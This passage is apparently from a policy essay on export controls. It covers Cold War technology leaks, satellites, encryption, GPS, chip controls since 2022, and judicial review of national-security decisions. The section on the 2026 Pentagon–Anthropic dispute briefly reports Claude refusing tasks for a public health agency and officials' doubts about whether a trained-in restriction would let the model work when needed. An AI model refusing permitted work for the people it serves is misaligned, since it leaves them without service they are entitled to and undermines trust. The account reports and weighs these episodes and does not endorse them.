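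The Pentagon was more alarmed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) described a Soviet programme that collected 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of Western hardware and about 100,000 documents a year, and helped more than 5,000 military research projects. It said that the Soviets had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics. Six months earlier, the CIA had predicted that they would fall further behind in computers throughout the 1980s. The American government evidently had no agreed view on whether the gap was widening or narrowing, or on the reasons.

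The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of a report published in January 1987, used this evidence most carefully. By the Soviets' own count, 70 per cent of the Western items they targeted and obtained were under some kind of security control. That share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, although Western governments had tightened controls in between. But Soviet collectors met only about a third of their requirements each year and paid at least twice the market price for smuggled goods. The panel concluded that controls raised the cost of acquiring technology but rarely prevented it.

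The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because goods that are openly for sale don't need to be smuggled. Asia Times gives CoCom much more credit, arguing that its restrictions and better enforcement helped keep Soviet electronics at least seven years behind, despite heavy investment and spying. The size of the lag fits that account and the CIA's equally well.

Selling technology can also keep a customer dependent. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* pointed out that engineers who study imported equipment lack the experience of designing it, so they may be poorly prepared to improve it. American officials used a similar argument in 2025 to defend selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

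### The Toshiba machine tools

The most notorious breach of CoCom's controls involved machines for making submarine propellers, which are quieter if their surfaces are smoother. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, arranged to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains that CoCom banned the sale of machines that could move a tool along three or more independent axes, and these had nine. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that it was exporting a two-axis model. Four five-axis machines followed in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment.

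Lawyers who later investigated the sale found that people at the top of Toshiba Machine had knowingly authorised it, The Christian Science Monitor reported. By the time the police made arrests in 1987, the three-year limit on prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed. A Tokyo court convicted the company only over later shipments of parts and software, and fined it 2 million yen, about $15,700. The trade ministry's one-year ban on exports to communist countries was estimated to cost the company over $100 million.

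Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. Merton traces the widely repeated figure of $30 billion mainly to what he calls a hyperbolic claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. American officials contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The Soviet navy had another reason to make its submarines quieter, because John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow until 1985, had told it how easily the Americans could hear them.

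The effort Soviet buyers put into the deal suggests they could not easily make such machines themselves, so the control probably held them back until it failed. It failed partly because officials in Tokyo and Oslo relied on the exporters' paperwork. Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence to five years and extended the time limit for prosecution.

### Nine billion dollars a year

The National Academies panel also wanted to know what controls cost the United States. Its consultant, Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, arrived at $9.3 billion for 1985. Most of that was lost sales to other Western countries, which he estimated in four steps:

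1. American officials had loosened and then tightened their reading of the controls on analytic instruments. From the trade data, Finan judged that the controls cut exports of these instruments by 7 to 12 per cent, and he used 10.
2. He applied 10 per cent to all goods sold to CoCom countries under individual licences, and adjusted it for other Western countries with his own scores for how badly controls affected trade there. This came to $3.8 billion.
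3. For goods under bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, he assumed half the rate and got $1.5 billion.
4. For related goods that needed no application, he assumed a tenth of the rate and got $0.6 billion.

These add up to $5.9 billion. Finan then added $1.4 billion of lost sales to communist countries and about $0.5 billion each for paperwork, reduced research, refused licences and lost profits. He calculated the job losses from the two sales figures:

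$7.3 billion × 25,800 jobs per billion ≈ 188,000 jobs

Nearly two-thirds of the total therefore depends on one industry. If Finan had used 7 per cent instead of 10 and changed nothing else, the total would have been about $7.5 billion; with 12 per cent, it would have been about $10.5 billion. He also counted some money twice, because companies would have paid for the research and earned the profits out of the same lost sales. Finan called the result an order-of-magnitude estimate and thought it was too low, since it left out small firms that never tried to export because the rules were so complicated.

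Economists' more basic objection is that workers and factories that lose an export order usually make something else, so the country loses only the difference in value. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs*, written for the Congressional Research Service, put that loss at 5 to 35 per cent of the lost sales. On Finan's $7.3 billion in lost sales, this would be between $0.4 billion and $2.6 billion. Finan instead applied multipliers to the same sales and estimated a loss of $17.1 billion in national output, more than six times the higher figure.

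Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary in charge of export controls, attacked the panel rather than the calculations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reports that he suggested its members cared more about business profits than national security. Some members did run high-technology companies, but the chairman was a former head of the National Security Agency, and another member had been secretary of defence.

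The Pentagon's own estimate of the benefits was no firmer. Military experts reviewed 79 refused applications and judged that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years. They assumed that the Soviets could not get the technology any other way and would have known how to use it. The same study put the cost of all Soviet acquisitions at $20 billion to $50 billion a year, and the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* repeated that figure. The National Academies panel found no support for the figure in the study's text, and the Pentagon did not supply the data when asked.

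Finan's most useful finding, which doesn't depend on the 10 per cent figure, is that about 94 per cent of the licensed trade was in goods below the highest level of military sensitivity. Foreign customers could most easily buy these goods elsewhere, so controls on them lost exporters the most sales and did the least for security. An American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

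Later estimates have had similar problems. When ITIF (2019), an American think tank, forecast the cost of controls on emerging technologies, it assumed that they would cut exports by 5, 10 or 20 per cent. Its estimates ranged from $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years, or about $2.8 billion for every percentage point assumed. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) used better data, matching American export records to the control list. It found that the share of exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also used the sudden restrictions on Russia in 2014 as a natural experiment, and concluded that the domestic costs went beyond the sales that the rules directly restricted.

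### Satellites

Communications satellites show how easily a market-share figure can mislead. They were on the munitions list until the 1990s, when Presidents Bush and Clinton moved them in stages to the Commerce Department's control. Manufacturers wanted faster licences, partly so customers could use cheap Chinese rockets.

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation, and their findings reached China before American officials had cleared them. A House committee concluded that this kind of help could make Chinese missiles more reliable too. In October 1998 Congress put commercial satellites and their parts back on the munitions list, with effect from March 1999. (Loral later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges.)

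The State Department now treated a foreign satellite with even one listed American part as an American military export. The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by advertising satellites free of such parts, and China launched one in 2005. Some of these satellites may have contained listed parts without customers knowing. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty for unlicensed exports of electronics, some of which had ended up in satellites for China.

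Merton reports that the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, and blames the 1999 controls. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) says the controls contributed to a fall in the American share of satellite components from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999.

The dates are a problem for both. The controls were in force for less than ten months of 1999, and a large satellite takes two or three years to build, so most of that year's deliveries came from contracts signed under the old rules. The controls can explain very little of the fall in components. As for whole satellites, about four of the ten years from 1995 to 2005 came before the controls. If the share fell at a steady rate, the loss divides like this:

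before the controls: 48 points × 0.4 ≈ 19 points

after the controls: 48 − 19 = 29 points

So the controls could account for at most about 29 points of the decline, and other things changed in those years. Demand collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended in 2000–01. The dollar was strong until 2002, which made American satellites expensive. Customers ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in an ordinary year, so a single contract could move the share by 5 points. American companies certainly lost their Chinese customers because of the controls, and probably lost some others who disliked the paperwork, but nobody has shown that the controls caused most of the decline.

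The share later recovered to about half, which Merton attributes to new commercial space ventures rather than to the change in the rules. The controls' benefit is as unclear as their cost. China put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, so the controls had not prevented it from building reliable rockets.

American manufacturers lobbied against the rule for more than a decade, and some officials agreed. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department warned in 1999 that "a second-class commercial satellite industry means a second-class military satellite industry", according to Issues in Science and Technology. But Congress had written the transfer into law, so no president could undo it alone. In April 2012 the State and Defense departments reported that most communications satellites could safely leave the munitions list. The defence act that President Obama signed in January 2013 restored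 the president's power to move them, and they returned to Commerce in November 2014. Congress kept the ban on exports to China, the country that had prompted the control.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department kept encryption software on the munitions list because American intelligence agencies wanted to go on reading foreign messages. From 1992 it quickly approved mass-market products if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. That allows about 1.1 trillion keys, and every extra bit doubles the number:

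2^56 ÷ 2^40 = 65,536

Netscape, which made the most popular web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days on about 120 borrowed computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

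In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but that exporting the same programs on a disk required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The department told him in 1992 that Snuffle was a munition, and in 1995 he sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that computer source code is speech. That December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that they required the government's permission to speak.

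President Clinton had meanwhile moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department by executive order in November 1996. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. Foreign customers had little reason to want key recovery. Patel struck down the new rules too, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed with her, two to one, but it then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case with more judges.

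The government loosened its encryption controls before the courts reached a final decision. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. By the end of July, five House committees had reported a bill to loosen the controls. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to private buyers in most countries after a single technical review. People who published source code only had to notify the department. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling, after the government said it did not intend to apply the remaining rules to work like his.

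Leung and colleagues say that the controls cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and did not stop encryption from spreading. This slightly understates the controls' effect. Few people change their software's default settings, so the weak foreign versions probably kept a good deal of ordinary traffic readable through the 1990s. But anyone with important secrets could get strong encryption elsewhere, and the weak versions outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

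### GPS and Galileo

America's allies have had their own reasons to distrust its control of a technology. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose signals anyone can receive. In 1990, the US Air Force began deliberately degrading the civilian signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 metres. Like export controls, this was meant to keep the best performance from rivals.

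Engineers soon found a way to correct the degraded signal. A receiver at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was running such a service, accurate to about 10 metres, which removed the errors the Air Force had added. Clinton ended the degradation on 1 May 2000.

The European Commission proposed Galileo, a satellite navigation system under civilian control, in February 1999, and European transport ministers approved the money in March 2002. They worried that Washington could degrade or switch off the GPS signal in a crisis, and they wanted the contracts for European industry. Poor accuracy cannot have been their main reason, because the civilian GPS signal had improved nearly two years earlier. Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, had written to NATO governments to object,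 which may well have strengthened the case for going ahead. In 2007 the United States announced that its next GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Galileo began its first services in 2016, after Europe had spent billions of euros on it.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a similar worry in allied countries after the June 2026 American order on Anthropic's models. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing capacity and keep open-weight models in reserve. Few of those countries could copy Galileo outright, because the cost of training a leading model has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year.

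### Chips since 2022

China and the United States differ in how much they spend on AI as well as in which chips they can buy, so the controls cannot explain every gap between them. Phenomenal World gives expected Chinese spending on AI in 2025 as $98 billion, against $320 billion for four American companies alone:

98 ÷ 320 ≈ 31 per cent

American companies would therefore probably have had more computing power even if China could have bought any chip. Phenomenal World also notes that many new Chinese data centres were underused in 2025, which is hard to explain by a chip shortage alone.

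Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a British and American government test, Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. The result is consistent with the view that export controls have held Chinese developers back, though Moonshot could evidently still build a model capable of such an attack. The scores don't show how well Kimi K3 would have done if Moonshot had been free to buy any chip.

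Another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had shaken confidence in the controls in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. Phenomenal World argues that R1 discredits the controls either way. If they had kept American chips out, China did not need the chips, and if DeepSeek had smuggled them in, the controls had failed. But DeepSeek may have obtained its chips legally. It said it had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. If so, the main lesson of R1 is that the first limit was too loose. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A House committee alleged that the company had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore, and if so, its public account was incomplete.

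The controls have been costly for Nvidia, which wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025 after the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip. In May of that year its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was campaigning against the controls, said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped from about 95 per cent to 50 in four years. The US government let H20 sales resume that summer, but Chinese regulators then told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, so lifting the control did not bring the customers back.

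China was already supporting its own chip industry when the American controls began, having set up a national fund for semiconductors eight years earlier, in 2014. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy AI chips from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, while controls on chipmaking machines limited how many chips those firms could make. Leung and colleagues argued in 2019 that most controls on AI would fail, with the likely exception of those on the equipment and expertise for making chips, where a few democracies still had an edge. Events since have supported that judgement, which also implies that how long the controls delay China depends on how long Chinese factories need to build their own machines. Nobody outside those factories can estimate that with much confidence.

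### What came before a withdrawal

| Control | Comparable product available elsewhere | Organised opposition | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites on the munitions list | European satellites | Manufacturers | Defence act of 2013, then new rules in 2014 |
| Strong encryption | Products from 35 countries | Software companies and civil liberties groups | Executive order in 1996, then new rules in 2000 |
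| Degraded GPS signal | Broadcast corrections | Civilian users and receiver makers | Presidential decision in 2000 |
| CoCom's embargo lists | Some, but not the main reason | Exporters and allied governments | Agreement among members in 1994 |

Foreign availability was exporters' best argument against controls, because restricting something a rival can buy elsewhere loses sales without keeping it from the rival. But foreign availability alone did not get controls withdrawn quickly. Alcatel was selling satellites without American parts years before Congress acted, and foreign encryption was easy to find through most of the 1990s. Withdrawal also required an organised industry that kept pressing the argument with Congress and the White House.

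The kind of legal change required mostly affected how quickly a control was withdrawn. Clinton could end the GPS degradation with one decision and loosen the encryption rules without waiting for Congress, though pending bills and a lost appeal gave him good reason to act quickly. Satellites took almost 16 years to return to Commerce because Congress had barred the president from moving them back on his own.

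In the three American cases, security officials also kept or gained something in exchange. The Pentagon had shown that it could jam GPS signals in one region without degrading them for everyone. The administration paired the looser encryption rules with a request for $80 million to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence. Congress kept the ban on satellite exports to China. An industry that wants a control lifted may therefore do better by offering officials another way to protect the same interest than by proving how much money it has lost.

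CoCom, by contrast, ended because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the allies no longer wanted to restrict trade with countries they were trying to befriend.

Some controls have survived these conditions, so the four withdrawals do not show that the conditions are sufficient for withdrawal. Jet-engine makers are well organised, and Britain and France can both make advanced turbines, yet the United States still controls hot-section know-how because the British and French governments also restrict its export. A foreign supplier weakens a control only if its own government would let it sell to the rival.

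## Who can check the government once it invokes national security?

Makers of satellites and encryption software spent years lobbying to have controls withdrawn. Most regulated companies can sue, which is a more direct remedy. An American agency making an ordinary rule publishes a draft, invites comments, explains its final choice and keeps a record of the evidence. A company that objects can ask a judge to review that record. The judge decides whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required steps and gave reasons that fit the evidence, but not whether the rule is wise. Agencies win many of these cases, but their officials have to write each decision knowing that a judge may read it.

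### What Congress removed from export control

Most of these duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act, and in 2018 Congress kept export control exempt from nearly all of that act (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024).

| Ordinary restraint | Position under the 2018 export law |
|---|---|
| Draft rules and public comment | Removed, except for emerging and foundational technologies |
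| Reasons for refusing an application | Removed, though BIS's own rules promise them |
| Hearing on a formal record | Kept only for penalties |
| Review by a judge | Removed |
| Public access to agency records | Kept in principle, but a separate clause protects licence information |

The Commerce Department must offer an exporter a hearing before fining it. Officials therefore have to give more procedural protection to a company they accuse of breaking the rules than to one whose licence they refuse. In an earlier export law, Congress softened the exemption from ordinary administrative procedure by stating, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, that it wanted the public to see new controls in draft where practicable.

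Congress did not mention constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that courts may hear them unless Congress clearly forbids it. An exporter can still argue that a control violates free speech, as Daniel Bernstein did over encryption controls, or that officials denied it due process or discriminated unlawfully. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the exemption in the older law partly because exporters could still bring these claims or argue that officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them.

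These routes are narrow. American courts have long held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade abroad, which makes a due process claim over a refused licence hard to win. In 2022 Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing, because only an extreme legal error would justify doing so. If BIS refuses a licence because an analyst misread a customer's ownership, the exporter cannot get a court to correct that ordinary mistake.

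### An air route and a security clearance

Judges have also limited their own role. In the 1940s two American companies, Chicago and Southern Air Lines and the Waterman Steamship Corporation, applied to fly between the United States and the Caribbean. The dispute between them reached the Supreme Court in five steps:

1. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that awarded routes, held hearings and chose between the applicants. Because the routes went overseas, the president had to approve the result.
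2. President Truman asked for changes, the Board made them, and he approved an order that gave Chicago and Southern a route and Waterman nothing.
3. Waterman asked a federal appeals court to review the order. Congress had allowed review of the Board's orders and had expressly excluded only those about foreign airlines.
4. The appeals court agreed to examine the Board's part of the decision, leaving the president free to have the last word.
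5. The Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to four. As the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *C. & S. Air Lines, Inc. v. Waterman S.S. Corp* (1948) puts it, the right of review did not apply to orders that needed the president's approval.

Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that the Board's choice was only a recommendation until the president approved it, so courts had nothing to review before then. After approval, the decision was partly the president's own judgement about foreign affairs and defence. Jackson argued that the president might have relied on secret intelligence, and that judges had neither the information nor the responsibility to second-guess him. Justice William Douglas answered in dissent that a court could check whether the Board had obeyed the law without touching the president's discretion. Without that check, he argued, the president's signature would protect an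 unlawful order. Douglas's argument was stronger, at least where the Board's mistake had nothing to do with foreign policy. Waterman never learned what security reason, if any, had favoured its competitor.

Appeals courts later allowed a little more review, agreeing to consider whether the Board had exceeded its legal powers. Congress went further, and now lets the president reject a route decision only for reasons of foreign relations or defence, not to favour one airline over another.

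*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy, citing his criminal record and past drinking, refused him the security clearance his job required, then dismissed him. He appealed to the board that hears civil servants' complaints. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether Egan was really a risk, because that was a prediction outsiders were in no position to make. The three dissenters thought Congress had given the board the power to review that judgment too.

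Lower courts have applied *Egan* well beyond clearances for submarine bases. In 1999 the appeals court in Washington used it to block a discrimination claim that would have required a jury to examine why officials refused a clearance. In 2013 another appeals court applied it to an accounting technician and a military shop employee whose jobs involved no classified information. But courts have also recognized limits. Four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims in *Webster*. In 2012 the Washington court left room for an FBI employee to sue the bureau if colleagues had knowingly passed on false reports about him. Judges still rarely ask whether a security prediction is right, though some will ask whether officials made it honestly.

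### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two courts had to decide how far this deference extends to an AI company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

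That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence (now officially of war), gave the company three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it did not. He also threatened to do almost the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

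Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws:

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
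| Where the company can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Lin set it aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The only risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with the company. He said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

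Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest, that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

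Joel Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, put the government's side well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

The D.C. Circuit found that argument more persuasive. In April, its judges had refused to suspend the second designation while they considered the case, though they agreed that it needed a quick decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic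 had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped government users from doing some tasks. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

Lin had read the same episodes differently. The refused tasks she described involved a public health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

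Katsas held that a supplier could be a risk without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that even if Anthropic had no kill switch, it trained each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever. He found no retaliation, because he thought the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation. He also considered any failure to give notice harmless, since Anthropic had later made its case to the Pentagon and lost.

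Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed alongside words such as "sabotage", meant hostile and deceptive acts, not a contract term that a company openly insists on. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are consistent on the definitions, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are much harder to reconcile on motive, perhaps partly because Lin was judging the whole campaign, including the president's order to every agency, while Katsas was reviewing one procurement decision.

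Katsas's point about future versions is serious for any military that relies on AI. But it applies to every company that trains its own models, and the government had conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it refused the Pentagon. The ruling therefore gives the Pentagon a powerful way to penalise a supplier for ordinary limits in a software licence. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar objection on behalf of technology companies, which have an interest in setting their own terms.

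On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In the meantime the second designation remains in force. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

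### When should judges defer?

Courts are slow. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took more than six months, in which time a smuggler could have moved many chips. Some evidence is secret for good reason, since explaining how officials know that a buyer is a front company may expose the source. Judges also know little about turbine coatings or model training. And if they wrongly allow something dangerous to be released, the release can't be undone. That argument decided the Progressive case about the hydrogen bomb.

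Courts can partly solve the secrecy problem by having a judge read classified evidence in private while the company sees and answers the rest. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit required officials to share their unclassified evidence with Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In August 2026 the court ruled similarly for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court left the label in place while officials corrected their procedure, so the ruling did little harm to security.

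Officials who don't expect to be questioned can get away with making mistakes or hiding them. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to release the accident report, saying that it would endanger secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report, though the justices could have done so. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and it contained no technical description of the equipment but a good deal about poor maintenance. The families went back to court alleging fraud and lost, because an appeals court thought that the government's original claim could have been honest.

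Favouritism is harder to detect, because a company that receives no reasons cannot show that officials treated a competitor better. Waterman was in that position. Retaliation may leave more evidence, as it did in Anthropic's case, but the evidence helps only if a court is willing to consider it. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, he would not answer yes or no.

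The usual reasons for deference were rather weak in the case before Lin. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though officials could answer that they were conducting operations abroad and needed to start the removal at once. It filed its whole record in public, so secrecy was not an obstacle. Its own rules called for a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary, but it relied on the contract negotiator instead. A judge can check points like these without deciding how dangerous a technology is.

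Judges often promise more scrutiny than they deliver. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", but the Court in that case accepted the government's judgement and upheld its ban on giving even peaceful training to terrorist groups.

### Congress then and now

If judges don't intervene, Congress is the main check left. The old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had advantages that no committee dealing with AI has today. It handled every atomic bill, had its own expert staff, and could demand secret information while officials were still deciding what to do.

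The best-known success of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came from a tour of NATO bases in late 1960. Members found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. They pressed for better protection, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. But the committee also promoted nuclear power enthusiastically and did a poor job of scrutinizing its safety, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

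Congress divides responsibility for AI among committees on the armed forces, intelligence, commerce, banking and foreign affairs. These committees often receive notices after officials have decided. Before using section 3252 against Anthropic, Hegseth had to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. His six identical letters discussed none, and Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more. The government argued in court that this silence showed the omission was harmless.

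According to PolicyRisk's *Administrative Procedure*, export law requires the president to inform committees in both houses of Congress before amending the export regulations. An "is informed" letter does not amend the regulations, so officials can apparently use one to restrict a single AI company without telling Congress first.

Congress could create a joint committee for AI, with cleared staff and a right to early information. It might become too close to the industry, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did, whereas separate committees at least have different loyalties. It would also have more trouble getting information than the atomic committee had. In 1946 the government owned the nuclear plants and the secrets, so the Atomic Energy Commission could answer most questions. The best evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that built it, and the committee would have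 to obtain it from that company, by subpoena if necessary.

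## How far has advanced AI moved into security control?

American officials had controlled AI chips for more than three years before they restricted the use of a finished model. Under the chip rules of October 2022, a company with a data centre in Virginia could still let customers in most countries use its models without seeking permission.

### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS first tried to control models in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its AI Diffusion rule, which companies had to follow from that May, divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could expect a refusal. Most other countries, about 120 of them, got a quota. Each could import chips with a combined total processing performance of 790 million through 2027, besides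 small orders and purchases by approved data-centre companies. Counted in Nvidia's H100 chips, the quota was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

The rule also added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Commerce Control List. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule controlled the weights, not the model's use. A bank in Brazil could have kept sending questions to an American model, but the developer would have needed permission to give the bank a copy.

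Poland and Switzerland complained about being in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, would not enforce it and would replace it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed the possibilities, including a stricter worldwide licensing system and new controls on places where smugglers were active, such as Southeast Asia. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026, with its new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours, is closer to the second possibility.

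### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It could help a hospital repair its systems or a criminal break into them. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a draft executive order would have given officials 90 days to examine such models before release. President Trump shelved the draft because he thought it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days.

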